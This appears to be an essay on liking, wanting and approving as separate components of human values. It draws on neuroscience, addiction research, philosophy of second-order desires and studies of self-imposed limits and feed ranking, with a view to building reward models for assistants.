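*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) traces liking (the pleasure of a reward) and wanting (the pull towards it) to different brain systems, so one can change without the other. Most theories of how rewards shape values instead assume that people are drawn to whatever feels good. Wanting, which Robinson and Berridge also call incentive salience, arises when a person encounters a reward or a reminder of one. It draws their attention and prompts them to approach. For example, Bob likes sugar while he is eating a biscuit, and wants it when he notices the packet on the counter.

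In everyday speech, "want" also covers plans. Bob wants to weigh less by June because he believes it would be good for him, but he can want this without feeling any pull toward the salad in his fridge.

People aren't always aware of liking or wanting something. In one experiment that Robinson and Berridge cite, flashes of happy or angry faces, too brief to notice, changed how much people wanted a drink afterwards. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* explains that researchers often put the two words in quotation marks when they mean reactions that may be unconscious, and write them without quotation marks when they mean feelings that a person can report.

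### How researchers measure them

Babies lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter. Apes, monkeys and rats make similar faces. To measure how much a rat likes a taste, researchers put a solution directly into its mouth and record these reactions. The rat doesn't have to go and get the solution, so its face can show pleasure even if the rat has no motivation to eat.

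Researchers measure wanting by how hard an animal works for a reward and how strongly it approaches cues for the reward, according to *Measuring anhedonia*. Some rats go to a cue that predicts food and nibble it, even though the food arrives somewhere else. Similarly, drug users sometimes pick up pebbles that look like lumps of the drug.

How strongly a cue attracts an animal can differ from the cue's value in the reinforcement-learning sense, which is the reward it predicts. Rats are more attracted to a cue that is followed by a reward half the time than to one that is always followed by a reward, although the reliable cue predicts twice as much reward on average.

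Both measures are indirect. Williams and Rhodes (2023), in *Guidelines for assessment of affect-related constructs*, point out that if pleasure is by definition something a person feels, a recording of their facial muscles can't measure it directly. Measuring wanting by effort also risks circularity. If a rat's hard work is the only evidence that it wants food, wanting can't explain why it works hard.

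### What dopamine does in rats

Until the late 1980s, Berridge and most of his colleagues believed that dopamine produced pleasure. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* credits the best-known version of this idea to the neuroscientist Roy Wise, who thought the brain translated dopamine signals into feelings of pleasure and euphoria. If he was right, rats without dopamine should stop licking their lips when they taste sugar.

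Berridge and his colleagues destroyed 98% to 99% of the dopamine in the parts of rats' brains most involved in reward. The rats never again ate, drank or pursued any other reward on their own, but they still licked their lips normally when sugar solution reached their mouths. These reactions weren't just fixed reflexes. When the researchers taught the rats to associate a sweet taste with illness, the rats began to gape at it, and a drug that makes food more palatable without involving dopamine increased their licking.

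The opposite experiment gave a matching result. When researchers stimulated the dopamine system electrically, rats ate more but showed no more signs of pleasure.

Pleasure seems to depend on small brain areas called hedonic hotspots. According to *Advances in the neurobiological bases for food 'liking' versus 'wanting'*, stimulating these hotspots strengthens facial reactions to pleasant tastes, and the hotspots are at least partly distinct from the larger circuits for wanting. It is easier to change wanting alone than liking alone. Changing dopamine alters only wanting, but opioids and other chemicals that increase liking in the hotspots also make animals eat more.

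### Rats that seek out shocks

An animal can even want something painful. Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, made neurons in rats' amygdalas sensitive to light and implanted optical fibres. Whenever a rat came within two centimetres of an electrified metal rod, a laser stimulated those neurons. Control rats received the same laser light, but their neurons didn't respond to it.

The control rats touched the rod a few times, kicked bedding at it as they would to defend themselves against a predator, and then stayed away. They averaged 1.75 shocks per session over three days. Rats that had all types of neuron in the target area stimulated averaged 13.9, and rats that had only neurons with the D1 dopamine receptor stimulated averaged 14.5. Many of the stimulated rats chewed the rod. When the researchers put a barrier the size of a shoebox in the way, these rats climbed over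 it and got about 10 to 12 shocks in 20 minutes.

On the fourth day the laser stayed off, and the average fell to between two and three shocks. It rose above 11 again when the laser came back on.

The shock itself seems to have added to the rats' attraction to the rod, beyond any enjoyment of the laser. Of the 35 rats that had a chance to turn on the laser by itself, 11 didn't do so, and these rats were nearly as attracted to the shock rod as the others. Any rat could have had the laser without the shock by waiting next to the rod, but none did. A similar rod that triggered the laser but gave no shocks attracted the stimulated rats no more than it attracted the controls.

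The laser is also unlikely to have made the shocks painless. The rats still flinched, and they began to avoid the rod almost as soon as the laser stopped working. Nguyen and Berridge caution that the rats may have wanted the rod as an object without wanting the shocks.

An observer who assumed that rats are noisily rational would conclude that touching the rod was rewarding. This conclusion would predict their behaviour well while the laser was on, but it would be a poor account of what was good for them. The experiment shows that a brain can produce strong wanting for something that hurts, but not how often this happens without artificial stimulation of the amygdala.

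### Patients and drug users

Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, so patients are a human counterpart to the rats without dopamine. Robinson and Berridge report that patients rate the pleasantness of sugar and milkshakes normally, even when they are apathetic about these and other rewards.

Some drugs for Parkinson's disease stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and up to 45% of patients who take them develop strong new urges, for example to gamble, shop or binge on food. Other patients crave L-dopa, which the body turns into dopamine, and some visit several neurologists to get more of it. These patients don't necessarily like the drug more than other patients do. In brain scans of such patients, the amount of dopamine released by L-dopa was related to how much they said they wanted the drug, but not to how much they said they liked it.

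People can also choose a drug without noticing any effect. In an experiment by Marian Fischman, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless and often insisted they had tried them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. In a similar study, opioid users worked for a dose of morphine that they said was a placebo.

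Robinson and Berridge interpret this as wanting without conscious desire or pleasure. But the drug may instead have strengthened whatever action came before it, and the users could have learned to press the button without feeling drawn to it. Either way, their choices revealed a preference for cocaine that they sincerely denied having. Those choices were a better guide to their next press than their denials, but it is hard to see why a dose they couldn't feel would matter to them.

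### Blocking dopamine and opioids in healthy people

If liking and wanting work in people as they do in rats, blocking dopamine should reduce wanting but not liking, and blocking opioids should reduce both. Korb, Götzendorfer and colleagues (2020), in *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption*, tested this with 131 volunteers. Each took the dopamine blocker amisulpride, the opioid blocker naltrexone, or a placebo. They could then squeeze a handle to earn sips of chocolate milk or gentle strokes on the forearm, and squeezing harder raised their chance of getting the reward they preferred. They rated how much they wanted each reward beforehand and how much they liked it afterwards, while sensors recorded activity in the muscles used for smiling and frowning.

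People on placebo squeezed at 80% of their maximum strength to get food, compared with 75% for those on the dopamine blocker and 74% for those on the opioid blocker. The groups were equally strong and worked about equally hard to be stroked, so general weakness doesn't explain the difference. Both drugs also made people frown more when they learned that food was on offer. Neither drug changed their ratings of wanting or liking.

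The evidence from smiling is weaker. In the placebo group, people's smiling muscles were more active for the rewards they liked more, but under the opioid blocker this pattern reversed. The difference between these groups wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.09), although a Bayesian analysis supported a difference. The result for the dopamine blocker fell between the other two and didn't differ significantly from either, so the experiment can't show that only opioids affect pleasure.

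Korb and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment could have missed small effects and that their dose of amisulpride was fairly low. The dose matters because amisulpride can increase dopamine activity at lower doses.

Two other experiments produced different patterns. In *Opioid antagonism modulates wanting-related frontostriatal connectivity*, Soutschek, Weber and colleagues (2021) gave the same two drugs or a placebo to 116 people, who rated how much they wanted and liked everyday items such as batteries and candles. In *Dopamine modulates the reward experiences elicited by music*, Ferreri, Mas-Herrero and colleagues (2019) had people listen to music in three sessions, each after taking levodopa (L-dopa), the dopamine blocker risperidone, or a placebo.

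| Experiment | Drug's main action | Wanting | Liking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korb and colleagues | Blocks dopamine | Less effort for food, same ratings | Same ratings, no clear change in smiling |
| Korb and colleagues | Blocks opioids | Less effort for food, same ratings | Same ratings, perhaps less smiling at favourites |
| Soutschek and colleagues | Blocks dopamine | Same ratings | Same ratings |
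| Soutschek and colleagues | Blocks opioids | Lower ratings (4.5 against 4.9 out of 10) | Same ratings |
| Ferreri and colleagues | Increases dopamine | Higher | Higher |
| Ferreri and colleagues | Blocks dopamine | Lower | Lower |

None of these experiments fully matches the results from rats. In the study by Soutschek and colleagues, the dopamine blocker should have reduced wanting but didn't, while the opioid blocker reduced wanting but not liking. The music study conflicts most directly with the rat results, because changing dopamine changed pleasure. ICREA, a Catalan research institution, suggests in a summary that dopamine may play additional roles in people, particularly in abstract activities like listening to music. Wanting and liking may also be hard to separate in music, since part of the pleasure of a song is waiting for the chorus.

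Pool and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring wanting and liking from animals to humans*, attribute many of the contradictions to how researchers measure wanting and liking. Someone asked to rate how much they want a chocolate will probably imagine eating it and report how pleasant they expect it to be. Expected pleasantness differs from liking, because the person hasn't tasted anything yet, and from the pull that a cue exerts on a hungry animal. The students in Zurich, for example, are unlikely to have felt much of a pull toward the batteries.

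This objection could explain why the drugs in Korb and colleagues' experiment changed effort but not ratings. But if researchers discount ratings that conflict with the theory, they also have to discount ratings that support it, and the evidence from patients with Parkinson's disease relies heavily on ratings.

### Addiction

Robinson and Berridge developed their distinction into a theory of addiction, which they published in 1993.

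1. When vulnerable people take a drug repeatedly, with breaks in between, their dopamine systems start to react more strongly to it. This is called sensitisation.
2. Sensitisation can last for years after they stop taking the drug.
3. Dopamine produces wanting but not liking.
4. Reminders of the drug therefore trigger more and more wanting, even if the drug gives no more pleasure than before.

The theory is meant to explain why people relapse months after withdrawal has ended, when they may not expect to enjoy the drug much. It covers only some drug users. Between 25% and 40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and many people who abuse drugs in their twenties stop without help in their thirties or forties.

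The extra wanting also varies with the situation. Flight attendants who smoke typically don't crave cigarettes in the middle of a long flight, but start to crave them near the end. If they smoked only to relieve withdrawal, we would expect the craving to build steadily from take-off.

Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction requires only that wanting grows out of proportion to liking, so liking need not decline. Critics have objected that addicted people often enjoy their drugs as much as ever. Robinson and Berridge agree that this is so, and accept some blame for the confusion because a figure in their 1993 paper showed liking in decline. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed alcohol use disorder wanted alcohol more over time, while their liking "remained high and stable".

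This is good evidence that wanting can grow by itself, but these drinkers didn't want something they disliked. We also can't say that they wanted alcohol too much for the pleasure it gave, because nobody knows how to work out how much wanting a given amount of pleasure justifies. The results also came from the drinkers' own reports, so Pool and colleagues' objection applies to them.

Other critics, including George Koob and colleagues, argue that addicted people mainly take drugs to escape withdrawal and other distress. Robinson and Berridge accept that many do, but reply that cocaine withdrawal can be mild and brief, and that many people relapse when they aren't distressed.

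Other theorists blame addiction on habit. The psychologist Edwin Guthrie was once telling a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid smoking when the visitor pointed out that Guthrie was smoking. He always lit a cigarette after eating, and had done so without noticing. Habit explains this lapse well, but it doesn't explain how addicted people keep finding new ways to get money and drugs.

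Some theorists deny that addiction is compulsive and say that people choose drugs as they choose anything else. Addicted people do respond to incentives and can often resist for a while. Robinson and Berridge reply that a compulsion can distort a person's choices without taking them away, as when a starving person can think of nothing but food. If those theorists are right, a drug purchase is evidence of what a person prefers, like any other purchase, but on Robinson and Berridge's view it may mainly reflect how strongly the person's brain reacts to reminders of the drug.

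The comparison with starvation is limited, because starving people need food and would hardly want anyone to discount their desire for it. The strength of an urge is therefore not enough to tell whether the urge is a distortion.

Evidence about addictions that don't involve drugs is mixed. Sassover, Kushnir and Weinstein (2024), in *Investigating mood-modification, withdrawal, and sensitization in compulsive sexual behaviour*, showed sexual films to people with and without compulsive sexual behaviour. Those with the behaviour reported more wanting but no more liking, as the theory predicts. But their wanting didn't increase as the films became more explicit, and in a separate experiment a bad mood reduced their craving for pornography, which doesn't fit how addiction is usually understood.

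### Choosing, feeling and remembering

Economists make a similar distinction. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) separates decision utility, the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, from experienced utility, how good or bad the outcome feels. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's numbers are decision utilities. The paper's example is a man with severe amnesia who has two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. He never remembers the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters every morning. They have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utilities.

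Korb and colleagues treat wanting as the counterpart of decision utility and liking as that of experienced utility. The match isn't exact, because wanting is only one influence on decisions. The man with amnesia, for example, decides without knowing what the faulty toaster will do to him, but he feels no excessive pull toward it.

Experienced utility also has several forms, which can disagree. For a visit to the dentist they would be:

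| Kind of utility | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Instant | How the patient feels at each moment in the chair |
| Total | The sum of those moments |
| Remembered | How bad the patient later says the visit was |
| Predicted | How bad the patient expects the next visit to be |

People's memories of an episode mostly follow the peak-end rule. Remembered utility is close to the average of the most intense moment and the last one, and the length of the episode hardly matters. In one study, colonoscopy patients rated their pain every minute during the procedure. The average of their worst and final ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with their later rating of the whole procedure. The procedure's length, which ranged from 4 to 69 minutes, had a correlation of only 0.03 with that later rating.

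In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) tested whether people would choose more pain over less. In one trial, 32 students held one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another, they held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to about 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When asked which trial to repeat, 22 of the students (69%) chose the longer one.

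The students' ratings, on a scale from 0 to 14, show how the rule leads to this choice. After 60 seconds, average discomfort was about 8.4 in both trials, and in the longer trial it then fell to about 5.7. If discomfort peaked at 60 seconds, the peak-end average is 8.4 for the short trial and about 7 for the long one, so the long trial seems milder in memory. But the long trial included an extra 30 seconds of discomfort, averaging about 7.

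The detailed results fit this explanation. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points at the end, 17 chose the long trial, while the other 11 split almost evenly between the two trials. In a repeat of the experiment without the continuous ratings, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

Kahneman and colleagues reject the explanation that the students accepted the extra pain because they cared about ending on a better note. None of the students mentioned a better ending as an advantage, and on average they wrongly said that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall. One student, after comparing how long the trials had lasted, muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense." The researchers also doubt that anyone would have kept a hand in the water after 60 seconds if they could have taken a towel instead.

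This does look like a mistake, but adding up moments isn't always the right standard. The sum in Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin's theory requires that each moment counts the same whenever it comes (time neutrality) and that its contribution doesn't depend on the other moments (separability). Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, raises philosophical problems with both assumptions. A hiker may prefer a walk that ends at the summit to one that starts there, even if every moment would feel equally good in either order. She can care about the order without misremembering anything. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin say their theory applies only where someone has already judged that experience is what matters.

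In a trial with 682 colonoscopy patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute for half of them. The extra minute was uncomfortable but often less painful than what came before, and these patients remembered the procedure as less unpleasant. An assistant that aimed to improve how patients remember the procedure would recommend the extra minute, while one that aimed to minimize their total discomfort during it would not. Either could be described as giving patients what they like.

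### How often wanting and liking come apart

The evidence that wanting and liking depend on separate systems is strongest in rats. Researchers have raised and lowered rats' wanting without changing their liking, although most of these experiments involved food and Berridge's own group carried out many of them. Evidence from Parkinson's disease and addiction also suggests separate systems, but it is harder to interpret because patients and drug users differ from other people in many ways. Experiments have not yet shown that the same chemicals separate wanting from liking in healthy people.

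Even if liking and wanting are separate systems, they usually work together. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* predicts that people will want things roughly in proportion to how much they like them, with addiction as the most prominent exception. A forum post called *wanting and liking* gives a more ordinary exception. People typically develop a sex drive before they have had sex, and sometimes before they know what it is, so the desire can't come from remembering that they liked it or expecting to like it.

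For most purchases, someone shopping for Bob could use what he chooses as a guide to what he enjoys, but biscuits may be an exception. The shopper could test this by having Bob rate each biscuit as he eats it and comparing how far he would walk for another, with the packet in sight and out of sight. If he would walk twice as far when he could see the packet but rated the biscuits no higher, seeing the packet would be increasing his wanting but not his liking. Keeping biscuits in a cupboard would then reduce his pleasure very little.

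## Approving

Approving means judging on reflection that something fits one's goals or self-image. Bob disapproves of eating the biscuits, so he would probably thank a shopper who hid them in a cupboard. Researchers can measure liking from a rat's facial expressions and wanting from how hard it works for a reward, but they mostly have to ask people what they approve of.

Goals and self-image can conflict. A woman saving for a house may think that charging her brother rent would help her save but would also make her someone she doesn't want to be.

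Approving isn't the same as moral judgement. Bob doesn't think eating biscuits is wrong, and he doesn't mind when his flatmate does it. Approving also differs from having other people's approval. A student may have her parents' approval for applying to law school but not approve of the plan herself. And it isn't the same as wanting something for a long time. A man may spend ten years planning revenge on a former business partner, with great patience and self-control, while wishing he could let it go.

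### Second-order desires

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, describes this kind of attitude more exactly. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as eat a biscuit. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. For example, a doctor who treats addicts may want to crave their drug, to understand the addicts, without wanting to take it.

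Bob wants his desire for health to determine what he eats, whereas the doctor doesn't want the craving to move him to act. Frankfurt calls Bob's stronger attitude a second-order volition.

Frankfurt compares two addicts who have the same physical condition and always give in to their desire for the drug. One hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to resist. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. He may plan cleverly to get the drug, but he never asks whether he wants to be moved by his desire for it. An observer who recorded only when each man took the drug would infer the same preferences for both.

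### Why the higher desire should count

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objects that a second-order volition is just one more desire. Adding it to a conflict increases the number of competing desires, but doesn't explain why any one of them is more the person's own. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare use hypnosis to illustrate the problem. Suppose a hypnotist makes Bob want his craving for sugar to determine what he does. Bob now has the right kind of second-order desire, but it hardly shows what he cares about. We could require a third-order desire in favour of the second, but the hypnotist could implant that too, and so on without end.

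Frankfurt first replied that the series stops when someone commits decisively to a desire, because no further question then remains for them. Watson calls this arbitrary. Frankfurt later appealed to satisfaction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* describes as an absence of "restlessness or resistance". Satisfaction stops the regress because it isn't a further desire. But people can stop resisting because they are exhausted, and a skilled hypnotist could presumably remove Bob's restlessness too.

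Watson argues that valuing and desiring have different sources. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet without seeing anything good in it. For Watson, people's values are the principles and ends that, in a "cool and non-self-deceptive moment", they would say define a good life. People usually ask what is worth doing before they ask which of their desires should win. Bob judges that his health matters, so he has a reason to want his desire for health to win.

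Michael Bratman instead looks to people's policies, such as a settled rule of not eating biscuits on weekdays. Others, including Gerald Dworkin, John Christman and Alfred Mele, look at how an attitude came about. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) calls this the procedural approach, in contrast to the structural approach of Frankfurt and Bratman. The procedural approach deals with the hypnotist directly, but because nobody chooses their own upbringing, its defenders have to say which unchosen influences are acceptable.

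Watson's answer seems the most useful for a model of values, because judgements come with reasons that the person and others can examine. But approval can still depend on appetite. Watson notes that many people would be sorry to lose their hunger and live on tasteless capsules, so they value eating partly because they enjoy it. A strong desire can also distort judgement temporarily. With the packet in his hand, Bob may sincerely think that one biscuit is fine, and regret that judgement an hour later.

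### Byrnes's hypothesis

Steven Byrnes thinks that people's approval of their own desires comes largely from a social drive, which he calls Approval Reward in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025).

1. People find it rewarding when someone they like or admire seems pleased with them, and unpleasant when that person seems displeased.
2. They also get some of this reward when they merely imagine what such a person would think.
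3. When people think about their own desires, they tend to imagine how those desires would look to others. Bob therefore feels good when he thinks of himself as wanting to be healthy, and bad when he thinks of himself as unable to leave biscuits alone.
4. After many such moments, he identifies with the desires that his friends and heroes would admire, and regards most of his other desires as urges.

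Byrnes argues that people's urges and the desires they endorse both come mainly from innate rewards, and that Approval Reward is the main source of the endorsed ones. He rejects the common idea that urges come from human nature while endorsed desires come from reason. His view doesn't contradict Watson's account of what valuing is, but it makes the "cool moment" less impressive, because an imagined audience may strongly influence Bob's calm judgement.

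The hypothesis could also explain how people stick to long plans. Someone who saves for three months to buy a car can't enjoy the car yet, but she can feel proud each time she puts money aside or tells a friend that she's saving. Byrnes contrasts people with AI agents that lack Approval Reward. An agent that wants something would normally also want to keep wanting it, because the main effect of wanting it is to make getting it more likely. But people are often happy for their desires to change, which makes sense if they mainly want to have the desires their friends would admire.

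If Byrnes is right, what people approve of in themselves should shift when the people they admire change their views, and much less when people they don't care about do. People who feel little Approval Reward, as Byrnes thinks some sociopaths do, should also feel less of a divide between their true desires and their urges.

No experiment has tested this directly. Byrnes argues from theory and everyday observation, and the brain cells he thinks produce the drive are hypothetical. Another explanation for the everyday observations is that people copy those they admire because they expect them to know what is worthwhile. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by telling volunteers that someone they admire approves of cold showers only because he misread a study. His approval should then lose its effect if it works as evidence, but if it works as Approval Reward, the volunteers should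 still be inclined to see themselves as people who take cold showers.

A woman who holds on to a value that everyone around her mocks seems to be a counterexample to the hypothesis. Byrnes thinks such people usually get their norms from elsewhere, such as historical figures or film characters. This may well be true, but the hypothesis rules out very little if any imagined admirer counts.

### Limits people set for themselves

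What people approve of often differs from what they do, and phone use makes the gap easy to measure. For *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults and had them install an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, about 42% of participants didn't want to change how much they used their phones, and about 40% wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth.

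The researchers let a randomly chosen group set daily time limits for each app. Changes took effect the next day, and most people couldn't immediately override a limit. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept using them into the final weeks. The group's use of the six apps fell by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to have the limits for three weeks.

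A second random treatment paid people $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. It was still 19 minutes a day below the control group's in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes below in the three weeks after that, which suggests that part of the original use was habit.

Allcott and colleagues combined these results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. Their later policy brief, also called *Digital addiction* (2026), reports that the figure was under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. The estimate assumes that what people choose in advance is what they really prefer. A critic could reply that people underrate how much they will enjoy their phones later, just as Bob may underrate how much he will want biscuits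 on Tuesday when he writes his shopping list on Sunday.

The participants' own reports give some support to the advance choices. Both treatments brought people's use closer to what they called ideal, and the effects were larger for those who had said they wanted to cut down. But although people got closer to what they approved of, neither treatment significantly changed their happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. The payments did raise an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores typically vary), a small effect that came mainly from better concentration.

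Take-up was probably high because the surveys guided people through setting limits to match their stated ideal. Few people use the similar tools already on their phones. The participants had also volunteered for the study, which took place early in the Covid pandemic, and they weren't representative of American adults.

People don't always approve of a limit they accept, either. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment on gym attendance with 1,248 people. It offered commitment contracts, in which people agree to a penalty if they miss a target and gain no money if they meet it. About half of those who took a contract to go to the gym more also took one to go less. Few people can have approved of both. Some may have wanted to please the experimenters, or not thought the offer through.

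Allcott and colleagues give three reasons this problem is less likely to affect their results. Their participants kept limits for 12 weeks instead of accepting a single unfamiliar offer. People who used the limits more also tended to show other signs of feeling they had a self-control problem. And a separate measure, how much participants valued the payments, implied that they perceived even larger problems. These are good reasons to think most of the limits reflected real disapproval, though they don't show that 31% is the right figure.

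### What Twitter users said they wanted

Companies that rank posts by engagement, such as clicks, replies and viewing time, treat behaviour as a guide to what users want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared engagement ranking with what users say they want. In February 2023 they had 806 American Twitter users install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

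| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with newest tweets (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies, whichever the author opposed | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political topics | −0.18 |

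Overall, people slightly preferred what the engagement ranking chose, so behaviour was a decent guide to their stated preferences on most topics. It was a worse guide for politics, where they preferred the newest tweets. All these effects were small to moderate. Wanting to see a tweet is also not quite the same as approving of it, since someone may want to see celebrity gossip and wish she didn't.

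Milli and colleagues then picked the ten tweets each reader had rated highest out of the roughly 20 collected. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than those in the engagement ranking, but mostly because fewer came from the reader's political opponents. They were also less hostile toward the reader's own side, and about as hostile toward the other side. An assistant that followed these stated preferences would have shown people a more one-sided picture of politics.

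They contrast this with a study of Facebook by Amanda Agan and colleagues, in which ranking by stated preference reduced people's bias toward their own race or religion. Perhaps people disapprove of favouring their own race but not of favouring their own party. The Twitter result could also reflect the small pool of tweets, which may have included few civil ones from the other side. Many tweets had tied ratings, and when the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and the selection became no more one-sided.

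A newer experiment suggests that people lose little when a feed contains less of this material. It compared an engagement-based feed, a newest-first feed, and one that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post very often (Northwestern University, 2026). The researchers analysed about 20 million posts over two months and surveyed users every week. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before.

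### How far to trust stated approval

These studies make a good case for asking people what they approve of as well as watching what they do. Approval also has an advantage on the endorsement test, because Bob is likely to accept a model built from his considered judgements. But what people say they approve of can be unreliable.

Small changes in wording can greatly change what people say they approve of. In a survey that Donald Rugg described in 1941, about 54% of Americans with an opinion said the country should forbid speeches against democracy. When others were asked whether the country should allow such speeches, about 75% of those with an opinion said no. Wording probably also affects how people answer questions about their own lives. For example, Bob may disapprove of "giving in" to biscuits but approve of "treating himself" to them.

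An audience also affects what people choose. In *Observability Increases the Demand for Commitment Devices*, people could agree to lose money if they didn't follow through on a plan, and more of them agreed when others would learn of their choice. The public choices may show what people want to be seen approving of. But if Byrnes is right, people imagine an audience even when they choose in private.

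People can also defend approvals they never gave. In 2012 Lars Hall and colleagues asked people in Sweden to rate moral statements on a paper survey, then secretly reversed some of the statements. When asked to explain their ratings, 69% of participants failed to notice at least one of two reversals, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said minutes earlier. Being able to give reasons for an approval is therefore weak evidence that those reasons produced it.

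Illness can also affect what people approve of. Jacinta Tan and colleagues interviewed young women with anorexia, some of whom said that being thin mattered more to them than avoiding death or disability. Unlike Bob, these women were acting on what they approved of. A model that relied on approval alone would treat their hunger as an obstacle to what they value.

### Whether reflection helps

A natural reply is to count approval only if the person still approves after informed or repeated reflection. Watson's "cool moment" is one version. Such reflection should remove judgements that depend on a passing craving or the wording of a question, but there is little direct evidence on whether it does.

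Some of that evidence comes from choices between gambles. In 2022 Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck asked people which rules, such as transitivity and independence, they wanted their choices to follow. People whose later choices broke a rule they had endorsed could revise either the rule or the choices, and many changed their choices to fit the rule, much as Savage did with Allais's problem. But in 1974, when Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave students arguments for and against independence, most of those who had violated it stood by their answers. Reflection seems to make people more consistent, but not always in the way theorists expect.

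In the gym experiment, Carrera and colleagues told some people how plans and later behaviour tend to diverge, which reduced demand for the contracts. The information may have led people to drop commitments they hadn't really thought about, but it may also have discouraged some who would have benefited. The reflective conversations in Blair and colleagues' studies may likewise have shaped people's judgements as well as clarified them.

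A better test would be to ask people about the same desire several times, varying the wording and the audience, and to give half of them time to reflect and relevant information in between. If reflection filters out distortions, the answers in that half should depend less on the wording and audience. People in that half should also regret acting on their answers less often a year later. Even then, consistent answers would be reassuring only if the distortions differed between occasions, because a belief someone has held since childhood would affect every answer.

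Watson describes a man who was raised to think that divorce is always wrong and still shrinks from it, although he sees no good reason to stay married. Reflection works well for him because his judgement already disagrees with his training. It works less well for another of Watson's examples, a man who believes that his sexual desires are the work of the devil. When he reflects calmly, he relies on the same beliefs that made him disapprove of those desires. Someone who chooses celibacy for a more fulfilling life can say what he is giving up, but the man who blames the devil sees no loss.

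Discounting every value that came from parents or a church would be too strict, since few values would remain. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* requires only that people be able to assess their values critically, and adds that manipulation and social conditioning can interfere with this ability. An observer could look for this ability by watching what happens when the man learns more about sexuality and meets people who live differently. If he comes to accept his desires, he may have discovered that a belief was false, or he may have found new people to admire. The first explanation would be more likely if he could say which belief he had given up and why, and if he still rejected it once back among his old friends.

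## Combining liking, wanting and approving into one score

Bob likes and wants biscuits but disapproves of eating them, and an assistant that shops for him has to decide whether to buy them. In their 2018 post, Schoots, Kavanagh and Linebarger proposed measuring liking, wanting and approving separately and combining them with an aggregation rule, a formula that turns several scores for a state into one. A machine could then maximise the combined score like any other reward function.

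### Eight combinations

In 2011, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, added approving to the older distinction between liking and wanting. If each of the three can be positive or negative, there are eight combinations. Alexander gave an example of each, and the 2018 post did the same.

| Liking | Wanting | Approving | Alexander's example | The 2018 post's example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | Romantic love | Experiencing love |
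| + | + | − | Heroin, for an addict who enjoys it but wishes he weren't addicted | Eating chocolate |
| + | − | + | Non-fiction, which he enjoys but rarely gets round to reading | Many hobbies |
| + | − | − | Heroin, for a non-addict who thinks he would enjoy it | Eating foie gras |
| − | + | + | Disc golf, which he plays every day and finds infuriating | Running, just before the runner's high |
| − | + | − | Coffee, for a friend who no longer enjoys it but has to have it | A drug that an addict no longer enjoys |
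| − | − | + | Working in a soup kitchen | Working |
| − | − | − | Torture | Torture |

These examples show that knowing whether two of the three are positive doesn't settle whether the third is. Schoots and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that the three are independent. But height doesn't settle weight either, and it is still a good clue to it. Liking is likewise a good clue to wanting, and the post itself suggests that people may enjoy things more when they approve of them.

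The table also doesn't show that liking, wanting and approving are a complete list, because any three features that can each occur with or without the others will fill eight boxes, even if more features exist. One reader of the post suggested adding "deserving", since some people who were abused as children want to be happy but feel they don't deserve it. Another described a soldier who carries out an order he doesn't like, want or approve of. Both cases might fit the existing list, because the soldier may approve of obeying orders in general, and feeling undeserving could be a way of disapproving of one's own happiness.

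Some of the examples are doubtful too. The post says that people must want to do something before they do it, so those who go to work every morning must, to some degree, want to go. The non-addict only predicts that he would like heroin. Several readers told Alexander that helping in a soup kitchen is more enjoyable than it sounds, though he replied that he had never found charitable work so.

### Turning attitudes into numbers

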